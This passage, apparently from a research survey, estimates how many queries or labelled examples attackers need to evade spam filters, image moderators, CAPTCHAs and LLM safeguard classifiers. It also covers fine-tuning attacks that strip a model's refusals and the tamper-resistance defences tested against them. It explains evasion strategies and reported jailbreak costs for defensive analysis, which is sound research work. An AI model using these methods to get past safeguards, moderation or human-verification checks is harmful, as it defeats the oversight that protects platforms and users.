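| Filter | Word list | Median changes to the message | Median queries | Most queries |
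|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 words | 23 | 261,000 | 6.5 million |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the runs ended within 17% of the minimal cost. The worst ended 50% above it, and the guaranteed maximum was 100% above it.

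These medians leave out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, the spammer never found a word that changed the decision, because the rules allowed changes only to the body of the email and another part of the message determined the result. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer would get round this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, which seems likely.

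The counts are large because the search tries each word on the list as a replacement for pairs of existing changes. Against maximum entropy, 10 changes make five pairs, and five times 23,000 words is 115,000, close to the median of 119,000 queries. For naive Bayes, with 23 changes, the same calculation gives about 264,000, against a median of 261,000. A shorter word list is therefore the obvious way to reduce the count. Against maximum entropy, cutting the list to the 1,000 most common words reduced the median to 10,000 queries, but the spammer had to make two extra changes.

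Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and say that an attacker who knows something about email could use far fewer queries. The figures are therefore too high to be a safe estimate of how many queries it takes to evade this filter. They do show that the number of queries rises with the attacker's standards. An attacker needs about nine queries to get any message through, ten thousand to get one through with a dozen altered words, and a hundred thousand to reduce the altered words to ten.

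### Evasion without learning the boundary

The searches described so far work on linear filters, whose boundary is flat. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any classifier for which either the blocked side or the allowed side is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with a ball or a box but not a ring. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do filters that block everything inside a sphere, or everything that satisfies every rule in a list of linear rules.

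Their method for a convex blocked side tests limits on how far the attacker can move from the ideal input, instead of working out the weights. Suppose the limit is a total change of 50, summed across features. The inputs within that limit form a diamond around the ideal input, and each corner raises or lowers one feature by the full 50. With 100 features there are 200 corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity means that it blocks everything in between as well, so the attacker needs a higher limit. If any corner passes, the attacker has an input that works. Binary search then narrows down the smallest limit that works.

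Getting within 10% of the minimal cost takes seven rounds when the starting range is 1 to 1,000, so the attack needs at most 1,400 queries for 100 features. A refined version scales better when the attacker wants high precision. Nelson and colleagues also prove that any method able to handle every classifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, at least as many queries as there are features, which leaves little room to reduce the number of queries at 100 features.

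At the end, the attacker still knows very little about the boundary, because the answers are consistent with a great many different classifiers. The attacker doesn't need to tell them apart, only to find one input that passes with a near-minimal change under all of them. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a longer version of the work, shows that the number of queries needed to copy a general convex classifier grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number needed to evade it does not. For linear filters, the two tasks take about the same number of queries if the attacker insists on a near-minimal change.

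The other case, in which the allowed side is convex, is much harder for the attacker. An anomaly detector that permits only inputs resembling normal traffic can have this shape. The allowed input closest to the one the attacker wants may not sit at a corner of the diamond, so checking the corners is no longer enough, and the attacker has to sample at random from inside the allowed region. The number of queries grows with the fifth power of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but at 100 features it is on the order of ten billion. Lowd and Meek give a more extreme example, in which the rule allows exactly two inputs. An attacker who has the farther one can find the closer one only by guessing.

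Defenders should be careful about taking comfort from the ten billion figure, because an attacker needs that many queries only to guarantee that the input is near the best one available. An attacker who accepts any improvement on the allowed example can still search along the line between it and the ideal input, which takes about ten queries.

All these results also assume that the attacker knows the features and can create an input with any feature values, and that the filter answers consistently and doesn't change during the attack. Nelson and colleagues list these requirements as obstacles for a real attacker and leave open whether near-optimal evasion is feasible against a filter that keeps learning.

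### When evasion has to take many queries

Upper limits like these show that an attack exists. A defender would also like a lower limit, a number of queries below which no attack can work. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) derive one in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* for an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the kind of data and the training method, but not the particular training examples.

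This attacker has a harder job than the spammer. After sending its queries, it must commit to a rule for altering inputs that fools the classifier at least half as often as the best possible rule would. This task, called wholesale evasion, falls between getting one message through and copying the classifier.

The limit comes from how unpredictable the trained classifier is, since training on different examples gives different boundaries. If some fixed rule would work against most of the possible classifiers, the attacker can use that rule and send no queries. If no fixed rule works against more than one in a million, the attacker has to use the answers to choose among many rules. Each answer has two possible values, so the attacker needs at least 20 answers (2²⁰ is about a million). The attacker is guaranteed to need 1,000 queries only if no fixed rule works against more than about one in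 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible classifiers.

Głuch and Urbanke compare two classifiers trained on the same artificial data, points along two parallel lines, one line for each class. The first, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gives every input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary is a jagged path between the lines, and the shape of each stretch depends only on nearby examples. An attacker who queries one place learns nothing about the boundary further along, so the number of queries has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The second classifier is a straight line fitted to the same data. An attacker can determine the whole line by finding two points on it with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

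They conclude that the number of queries is closely connected with the classifier's degrees of freedom, the number of separate values needed to describe its boundary. A straight line in a plane takes two. A boundary shaped like a stretched sphere in d dimensions takes on the order of d², and for a simplified version of that case they prove that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. The VC dimension, which governs how many random examples a copy needs, doesn't capture the connection, because some classifiers require far more queries than their VC dimension. They left the exact relationship as an open problem.

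Under certain conditions, accuracy also gives protection, but very little. If the classifier's mistakes aren't concentrated in predictable places, the number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need grows only logarithmically as its error rate falls. For a classifier that errs on one input in a million, and that a fully informed attacker could fool half the time, the formula guarantees about 17 queries.

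An attacker who wants to get one particular message past the nearest-neighbour classifier needs to explore only the part of the boundary near that message, so the complexity of the rest doesn't stop them. Głuch and Urbanke's result is useful mainly as a warning about simple boundaries, because if a few numbers describe the filter, any attacker can learn it with a few queries.

### Which queries to count

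The spam experiment reported total queries but not how many the filter blocked, though the design of the search allows a rough estimate. Whenever the filter allows a trial message, the attacker adopts it, and it has one fewer change than the previous message. The filter can therefore allow only about as many trials as there were changes at the start, probably a few hundred, so it must have blocked nearly all of the 119,000 queries in the median attack. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, that would use up about 17,000 accounts.

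Debenedetti and colleagues propose counting the two kinds of query separately and adding them up at different prices:

cost = total queries × base price + flagged queries × price of a flag

Every query uses up resources such as bandwidth and upload allowance. If the filter flags a query, the operator may also respond, and may go as far as closing the account. This risk applies to any flagged image, even a photo of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography, but not to a prohibited image that gets past the filter.

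Attacks designed to keep total queries low still had many of their queries flagged. In six tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

An attacker can get fewer messages blocked by sending more of them. With the capital-letters filter from the previous section, binary search took seven messages, of which the filter blocks three or four on average and sometimes all seven. If the attacker starts from no capitals and adds one point at a time, the search may take up to 100 messages, but the filter blocks only the last. A compromise is to go up in steps of ten until the first block, then go back to the last message that passed and go up one point at a time. That takes about 20 messages at most, and two blocks. This is known as the egg-dropping problem, where the task is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall,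 with only one or two eggs to break. Each block corresponds to a broken egg.

Reducing the number of flagged queries can take a few extra queries or very many, depending on the attack. The table gives median counts for two attacks on the image classifier, calculated from the totals and ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report. One attack limits how far any single pixel may change, and the other limits the total change to the image.

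| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each pixel, original | 244 | 84 |
| Limit on each pixel, fewest flags | 103 | 287 |
| Limit on each pixel, compromise | 138 | 77 |
| Limit on total change, original | 953 | 799 |
| Limit on total change, fewest flags | 611 | 1.1 million |

The compromise in the third row is better than the original on both counts, so an attacker would have no reason to use the original. The method in the last row uses 342 fewer flagged queries but over a million more unflagged ones, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

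Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter. Facebook blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while an ordinary user could upload 1,000 photos to a single album. They put the ratio at between 1,000 and 10,000, so the last row is borderline. They also ran the first kind of attack against a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, and the redesigned version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. At seven violations per account, the original would need 25 accounts and the redesigned version 12. These account figures are a projection, because the detector was a paid service that expects such images and doesn't penalise anyone for sending them.

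Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) argue in *Rewriting the Budget* that this gives unflagged queries too little weight. X (formerly Twitter) lets an account post 2,400 times a day. They calculate that 100 flagged queries might use up 10 accounts, but the million unflagged queries sent alongside them would take about 400, if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily limit. Their figures imply that one flagged query uses up as many accounts as about 240 unflagged ones, a ratio well below the earlier estimate.

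Most of the disagreement is about how long the attacker is willing to wait. An attacker who waits for the limit to reset doesn't need the 400 accounts, but sending a million posts from 10 accounts takes six weeks. An operator can therefore make attacks harder in two ways: penalties for flagged queries use up accounts, and limits on ordinary queries use up either accounts or time. The method that triggers the fewest flags is also the one that a limit on ordinary queries hinders most. As a single figure for defenders, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the number of flagged queries before an attack succeeds, though reporting both flagged and ordinary queries lets readers apply their own prices.

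Both papers deal with images, so the counts don't carry over to filters on messages or chat requests, though the accounting does.

The known figures for classifiers now in use are either very low or very high. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple changes, which an attacker can choose without sending any queries, got some previously blocked images past three commercial image-moderation services. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that, using accounts exempt from bans, it had got past Anthropic's classifiers with 660,000 automated queries, costing about $330, and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000, costing about $210.

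## What CAPTCHA research shows about how few labels suffice

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. In the classic version, the visitor types in a few distorted letters before opening an account or posting a comment. Spammers have a reason to automate this, and researchers have been publishing programs that do it since 2003. Their papers often report how many labelled images a program needed and how often it then passed, for tests that large websites were running at the time. CAPTCHAs therefore have the longest public record of how many labels it takes to defeat a deployed test.

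A labelled example here is an image paired with the text it shows. The attacker learns the test's answers, whereas someone attacking a safeguard classifier learns which inputs it allows. Anyone who can read can label a CAPTCHA at home, at no risk, and the label will nearly always match the website's. Nobody outside the company can label a borderline chat request with the same confidence, because the correct label is whatever the classifier outputs. A CAPTCHA solver also has to work on a fair share of ordinary images, while evading a safeguard takes only one input that gets through. The counts below are therefore poor estimates of how many labels it takes to evade a safeguard, but they are better evidence of how far an attacker can reduce that number by using knowledge from elsewhere.

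A CAPTCHA solver doesn't have to be very accurate. *CAPTCHA Recognition with Active Deep Learning* (Stark, Hazırbaş and colleagues, 2015) gives the designers' goal as a test that people pass at least 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. Researchers usually call a scheme broken once a program solves 1% of its images, which is enough for a spammer if the website allows repeated attempts.

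### From 2.3 million labels to 500

Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018) report in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* that the standard approach, training a neural network on real images alone, needed over 2.3 million labelled images to learn Google's reCAPTCHA. Their labellers took up to two hours to label 500 images. At that speed, one person working full time would need about four and a half years to label 2.3 million.

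Their solver needed 500 real images for each scheme. A network trained from scratch has to learn to recognise letters under many kinds of distortion, and also the style of one website's CAPTCHAs, such as the fonts and how tightly the characters are packed. Only the style has to be learned from the website's own images. The network can learn the rest from computer-generated imitations, which need no manual labelling because the program that draws them also chooses the text.

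The researchers first trained an image generator on the 500 real images, adjusting it until a second network, trained to distinguish real images from imitations, detected fewer than 5% of the imitations. They then trained a solver on 200,000 generated images and retrained its later layers on the same 500 real images to correct errors it had learned from the imitations. They left the early layers unchanged because these detect features common to all lettering, such as strokes and curves. Before the solver processed each image, another network, trained on 20,000 imitations, removed background noise and stray lines.

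In effect, this method replaces labels with computing time. The generator took about two days to train and the solver about five hours, but the final correction took less than five minutes.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 33 schemes. Eleven were in use on 32 of the 50 most popular websites, and the other 22 came from earlier research. On the 11 current schemes, a solver trained only on imitations read between 0% and 83% of real images correctly. After correction with 500 real images, the range was 3% to 92%. Accuracy rose from 7% to 78% on Wikipedia's scheme and from 37% to 70% on Microsoft's. It reached only 3% on Google's, but that still counted as breaking the scheme, which no earlier attack had done. The generator couldn't reproduce Google's fonts and distortions well, so the solver learned little from the imitations, and 500 real images were too few to make up for it.

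They also compared their solver with four earlier ones on 24 schemes, and it did better on every scheme, usually by a wide margin. On one Yahoo scheme, the success rate rose from 5% to 75%. On the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA, it solved 87.4% of images, the same accuracy that earlier research had measured for people. One of the four earlier solvers, which George and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017, was also designed to learn from very few examples, but it modelled the shapes of letters instead of training a large conventional network. It solved 66.6% of the same reCAPTCHA images and 57.1% of PayPal's, against 87.4% and 92.4% for the newer solver. Two different methods therefore worked without millions of labels, which suggests that the figure of 2.3 million was due more to inefficient learning than to the difficulty of the test. A defender who measures a high label count with one kind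 of learner could likewise overestimate how many labels an attacker needs.

Making the images harder gave only limited protection against the solver. Rotating the letters had almost no effect, and the solver still read 93% of images with distortion alone. Overlapping the letters worked best. As the overlap grew from 4 to 10 pixels, the solver's success rate fell from 65% to 25%, but earlier research had found that people struggle once the overlap passes 6 pixels. In a small study with 20 participants, people read 69% of the hardest images and the solver read 40%. Operators of safeguard classifiers face the same trade-off when they lower the threshold for blocking, because stopping more attacks also means blocking more legitimate users.

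### Fewer than 500

For most schemes, the solver's success rate dropped sharply when Ye and colleagues used fewer than 400 real images. In *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) got below that number by making better imitations and choosing more carefully which images to label. Their generator learned from 1,000 real images without using any labels. They then corrected the solver with 100 labelled images, checked which characters it still misread, labelled 100 more images containing similar characters, and repeated this until they had labelled 500. This is a form of active learning, which an earlier section covers.

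The table shows the percentage of real images that each of the two solvers read correctly on four websites that both teams attacked.

| Website | 2018 solver, imitations only | 2018 solver, 500 labels | 2020 solver, imitations only | 2020 solver, 100 labels | 2020 solver, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sina | 41 | 53 | 85 | 90 | 98 |
| Weibo | 5 | 44 | 80 | 85 | 91 |
| eBay | 52 | 87 | 74 | 85 | 92 |
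| Wikipedia | 7 | 78 | 27 | 75 | 88 |

On Sina and Weibo CAPTCHAs, a solver trained only on better imitations beat the older solver, which had used 500 labels. An earlier attack on Sina's scheme reached 86% with 10,000 real labels, and the 2020 solver exceeded that with 100.

Real labels helped most when the imitations closely resembled the real CAPTCHAs. On Wikipedia's scheme, the first 100 labels raised the success rate by 48 percentage points, and the next 400 added only 12. Microsoft's newer scheme had two rows of characters in several decorative fonts, which the generator copied badly. On that scheme, the first 100 labels added about one point, and all 500 raised the success rate only from 22% to 34%.

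The counts in this study leave some labels out. Li and colleagues used a separate set of 500 labelled images to find the characters that the solver misread, so the solver with "500 labels" depended on 1,000. They also used 1,000 labelled images to find which characters Weibo never uses. Neither omission changes the overall picture, but a report that an attack took 100 labels may not count those used to tune it.

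Unlabelled images also help, and an attacker can download them. A network can learn a good deal about a CAPTCHA scheme's lettering by filling in hidden patches of its images before it sees any labels. By 2023, a solver that combined 500 labelled images with several thousand unlabelled ones could read over 80% of the Google CAPTCHAs on which Ye and colleagues had managed 3%.

Imitating labelled examples is harder against a safeguard classifier, because writing a request doesn't reveal whether the classifier will block it. An attacker has to get substitute labels from the published policy or another model, but could still correct them with a few labels from the classifier itself. The number needed would depend mainly on how closely the substitute labels agree with the classifier. A few hundred might be enough if they agree well, but would achieve little if they agree badly, as the imitations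 of Microsoft's scheme did with the real images.

### Labels that the website gives away

When a website accepts a CAPTCHA answer, it confirms that the answer was right. A solver can therefore collect correctly labelled images by taking the test, with no human labeller. Stark and colleagues built a training method on this idea.

In one CAPTCHA study, researchers started with a network that had learned from 10,000 labelled images and read only 9.6% of new ones correctly. They gave it 50,000 more images, kept 5,000 of those it got right, added these to the training set, and trained it again. They did this for 20 rounds.

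The experiment compared several ways of choosing which correct answers to keep. It measured how unsure the network was by dividing the probability of its second choice for each character by that of its first, then averaging the ratios over the six characters. The ratio is 0.89 if the network gives "q" a probability of 45% and "g" 40%, but only 0.03 if it gives "q" 90% and "g" 3%.

The learning curves plot accuracy against training time for four choices of training data: all the correct answers, a random selection, the most certain and the least certain. The network improved most when it learned from answers that were correct but uncertain. These also worked best in a second experiment, where each round replaced the training set with 10,000 correct answers from 100,000 new images. Active learning relies on the same principle, that a model learns most from the cases it is uncertain about.

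Stark and colleagues note that learning from wrong answers would work better still, but the website doesn't reveal the right answer. Their network chose among 62 characters in each of six positions, which allows about 57 billion answers. An acceptance identifies the right one, which is worth up to 36 bits of information, while a rejection rules out only one. A safeguard classifier's decision never gives more than one bit, but an attacker can learn as much from a block as from a pass.

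The attacker also has to make many failed attempts to get these free labels. At an accuracy of 9.6%, 50,000 answers produce about 4,800 labels and 45,200 failures, which a website can count against the sender just as an AI company counts flagged queries. The full procedure takes a million answers to add 100,000 labels. Failures become rarer as the solver improves, so an operator has the best chance of noticing this kind of attack at the start. Stark and colleagues didn't face this problem because they generated their own images and checked the answers themselves. Their images used a single font and left out the usual line through the text.

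In *Semi-supervised deep learning approach to break common CAPTCHAs* (2021), Bostik, Horak and colleagues did without the starting set of hand-labelled images too. They combined brute-force guessing with transfer learning and assumed an attacker with a large network of machines, like those used to flood websites with traffic in denial-of-service attacks. Such an attacker can make a great many wrong guesses, and a limit on failures from each address would be less effective against them than a limit across the whole site.

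### Solving CAPTCHAs with no labels of one's own

General vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now solve many CAPTCHAs without training on the particular test. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on ten types of CAPTCHA. The models worked on a web page, clicking, dragging and typing as a visitor would, and then submitted an answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the three best models solved.

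| Type of CAPTCHA | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing distorted text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dragging a slider into place | 98 | 92 | 69 |
| Clicking objects in a photo in order | 97 | 86 | 44 |
| Fitting a jigsaw piece | 98 | 77 | 96 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96 | 68 | 74 |
| Choosing images by category | 98 | 73 | 98 |
| Finding a missing patch | 98 | 73 | 97 |
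| Clicking icons in order | 56 | 28 | 25 |
| Restoring scrambled tiles | 97 | 54 | 37 |
| Rearranging a board | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Average | 90 | 74 | 70 |

Attackers once needed millions of labels to solve text CAPTCHAs. They now need none, because they can use models that companies have already trained on enormous amounts of text and images. The weaker models in the test solved between 42% and 83% of the text CAPTCHAs and almost none of several other types.

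The stronger models' remaining mistakes came more from acting on the images than from reading them. They lost track of the click order or of how earlier moves had changed the puzzle. All of these models are several releases old, so an attacker could probably do better today.

Other tests give lower figures, partly because they use different puzzles. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports 57% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Flash. In October, *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reported a best result of 47% on 225 puzzles of 20 types, using the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. That system adds software that helps a general model analyse the puzzle and check its work, and it scored 21 to 26 percentage points higher than a standard browser-controlling agent with the same model. *CAPTURE* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 kinds of puzzle from 31 companies and found that they were still less accurate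 than people.

An attacker who solves only some CAPTCHAs can still succeed if attempts are cheap. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) summarises two earlier systems built on general models. One solved 61% of puzzles across 26 types at $2.40 per 100 solutions. The other solved 64% of a set of reasoning puzzles at $3 to $13 per 100.

### How CAPTCHA makers have responded

Many large websites stopped using distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that Google, LinkedIn and Alibaba had moved to sliders or to checks that run in the background. Tencent still used text, but drew its images from a pool of only about 4,500, so an attacker could have labelled them all and would not have needed a solver.

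Another response was to alter the images in ways that mislead a neural network but that people don't notice. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* that this greatly reduced the success of their own attack. They had already noted in their 2018 paper that such alterations work against a particular solver and can fail when the attacker changes it slightly.

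Salman and Bicakci tested how quickly an attacker could recover after a CAPTCHA operator altered its images to defeat the attacker's image recogniser. They used CAPTCHAs in which visitors pick out every square showing a bus or a bicycle, and paired a small, fast recogniser with a slower general model. The alterations cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to 0%, but the general model still got 75% of the altered images right. Retraining the recogniser on the general model's answers raised its accuracy to 65%, while perfect labels would have raised it to 71%. In a simulated year in which the operator devised new alterations every month, the recogniser recovered every time.

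They used the same approach to teach the recogniser new kinds of object, as an attacker would have to do if the operator added a category. The recogniser had originally learned 13 categories from 14,000 labelled images. To add another, the researchers took a few new images labelled by the general model, mixed in an equal number from each of the old categories, and retrained the recogniser. The table shows the share of images of the new object that it then recognised, averaged over ten runs.

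| New category | 3 new images | 5 new images | 10 new images | Most images tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 76% | 86% | 96% | 98% (23 images) |
| Tractor | 70% | 74% | 84% | 88% (15 images) |
| Boat | 28% | 48% | not tested | 48% (5 images) |

One puzzle usually contains three to five images of the target object, so a solver could collect enough taxis from about two puzzles. The figures are rough because each run tested the recogniser on only five images, but the difference between taxis and boats is still informative. Nearly all the taxis were yellow saloon cars, which the recogniser could treat as a special case of the cars it already knew, while the boats ranged from rowing boats to yachts. Safeguard rules may follow the same pattern, so that a new rule takes few examples to learn if it is narrow and resembles existing ones, and more if it is broad and covers dissimilar requests.

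Some operators now check how a visitor solves the puzzle as well as the answer. Song and colleagues simulated this by also requiring a plausible record of clicks and drags on eight of their ten puzzle types. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71% to 45%, and GPT-5.4's from 66% to 26%. Labelled images don't help an attacker pass this check. The attacker needs examples of how people move a mouse, or the website's verdicts on many attempts. The researchers wrote their own rules for the experiment, so the results don't show how well the checks on real websites work.

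Researchers are also designing puzzles around the weaknesses of current models. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduces 27 new types, including timed ones, that are meant to be easy for people to solve by intuition and hard for a model that works step by step. Software generates the puzzles and their answers, so the supply of many types is practically unlimited, and an attacker can't label them all in advance as was possible with Tencent's pool. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a CAPTCHA based on motion. Ye and colleagues note that researchers had already defeated an earlier video-based product, NuCaptcha, so motion alone has not been a lasting defence.

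A model trained on a type of puzzle may solve it even when general models can't. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, the researchers trained an openly available model on examples of CAPTCHA solving, and its success rate rose from 39% to 84%, well above the general models in the same test. Automatic generation could make the training examples easier to obtain. An attacker who works out the rules behind a type of puzzle can write a program that generates both puzzles and answers, as Ye and colleagues did with distorted text.

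## How many examples it takes to fine-tune a safeguard away

An attacker who can fine-tune the guarded model until it stops refusing doesn't need to search for an input that passes. The labelled examples here are requests paired with the answers the attacker wants.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or see what others train them to do. Filters that come with the model give little protection because users can delete them. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions an online tutorial for removing an image generator's filter in five seconds. Any safeguard that lasts has to be in the weights.

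With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and uses the resulting model, while the developer keeps the weights. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Providers moderate the uploaded data, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which training data got past such checks and still removed a model's safeguards. In the paper's own tests on open models, even harmless data could weaken refusals, and a check for harmful examples won't catch that data.

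A provider has other defences that the publisher of an open model lacks. It can add safety examples to the customer's training run, repair the model afterwards, and keep its classifiers running around the fine-tuned model. A rejected upload is equivalent to a flagged query, so the useful number for a service is how many examples an attacker needs when those examples must also pass the screening.

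### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training is shallow compared with the training that gave a model its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden ability back.

Training away a model's refusals takes few examples because each example of answering a forbidden question makes the model more likely to answer others. It may already know those answers. Teaching the model knowledge it lacks takes more text, because a document about one fact teaches only that fact and perhaps a few related ones. The attacker therefore needs text covering most of what they want the model to know.

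It isn't always obvious which kind of safeguard a model has. Developers can try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge often remains in a form the model doesn't normally use. Fine-tuning can reveal this. If a small amount of training on unrelated text restores a model's score on a forbidden subject, the model must have still contained that knowledge, because the unrelated text can't have taught it.

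### What to count

There are three ways to measure how much training an attack took. The number of distinct examples measures how much material the attacker had to collect. The number of training steps is how many times the attacker updated the model, usually on a small batch of examples each time. For example, one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of ten takes 100 steps, and three passes take 300 steps with no new examples. The number of tokens accounts for the length of the examples, which can range from a sentence to a scientific paper.

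The count should stop when the model reaches an unprotected baseline. For refusals, the baseline is how harmful the same model becomes when the attacker trains it without the defence. For missing knowledge, it is the score of a model that learned the subject normally.

The score a model could get by guessing sets the low end of the scale, and evaluators can easily get it wrong. Random guessing gives 25% on a test with four choices per question, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% on a widely used biology test. They therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

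The model must also remain useful, because a damaged model may agree to every request but carry them out badly. When Hossain and colleagues chose attacks purely for harmfulness, one model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. They then counted an attack only if it reduced that score by no more than a tenth.

Henderson and colleagues turned the number of examples into a quantity that a defender can try to reduce:

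gain from n examples = best score of the pre-trained model after training on n examples − best score of an untrained model after training on the same n examples

"Best" means the best result the attacker can get within a fixed budget for trying different training methods. If the pre-trained model reaches 85% with 100 examples and an untrained one reaches 60% with the same 100, the gain is 25 percentage points. A gain of zero means that, on that task, the attacker needs as many examples with the pre-trained model as with an untrained one.

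### Rehearsing the attack

Henderson and colleagues tried to eliminate this gain by simulating the attack during the defender's training. At each step, their method fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do worse. A second objective keeps the model good at a permitted task. They call the result a self-destructing model.

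They tested the method on a very small language model that read professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They first had to replace all the pronouns, because with pronouns left in, even an untrained model passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove. The simulated attacker could then train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings. The attacker did about as well with the protected model as with an untrained one, although the defender had trained against attacks of only 16 steps. The test did not cover longer attacks, and the defender had to know the harmful task in advance.

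*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a model with eight billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when the defender only tries to make the attacker's training fail, the model learns to disrupt just the first few steps of that training. Their method, TAR, instead trains the model so that the attacked copy's predictions on the forbidden subject are as uncertain as possible, which hindered the rehearsed attacks throughout.

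TAR was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly on tests of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
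| Biology | 71 | 61 | 35 | 67 | 55 |
| Chemistry | 48 | 44 | 27 | 68 | 57 |
| Cybersecurity | 46 | 41 | 29 | 68 | 61 |

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was weaker against some forms of fine-tuning not simulated during training.

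### Running the same attack again

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the defence without increasing the attacker's budget. They ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on the biology test. Those results fell within the range Qi and colleagues saw, but the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

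An attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest, so averaging over runs makes a defence look stronger than it is. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries and an 89% chance in ten.

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in a defence called Representation Noising. Its developers had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test always used the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one in two of the three attack settings they tried.

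They also found that the first released TAR model had kept more biology knowledge than its standard test score indicated. It scored around 25% on the biology test in the standard format, but over 45% when the evaluators put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, without any training. A second release fixed this, but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the original model. The TAR paper's figure of about 11 points of lost general knowledge had therefore understated how much the defence damaged the model's abilities.

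Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attacks. A claim about a model's durability should likewise state which kinds of modification it covers.

### What a longer attack shows

Two protected models might both refuse almost everything after 500 steps of harmful training, but one might still refuse after 5,000 steps while the other starts complying at 600. Seeing this difference requires testing past 500 steps, for example with a learning curve, which plots harmfulness as training continues. Recording general ability at each point also shows whether the attacker ended up with a useful model.

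Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, drew such curves for six recent defences on four open models. Each attack trained a model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, in 3,375 steps. The researchers measured the model at 21 points during each attack and repeated the attack at three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the model, for a total of 72 runs on protected models. They also ran the same attacks on the unprotected versions.

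The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were. It was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one reached 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did without a defence.

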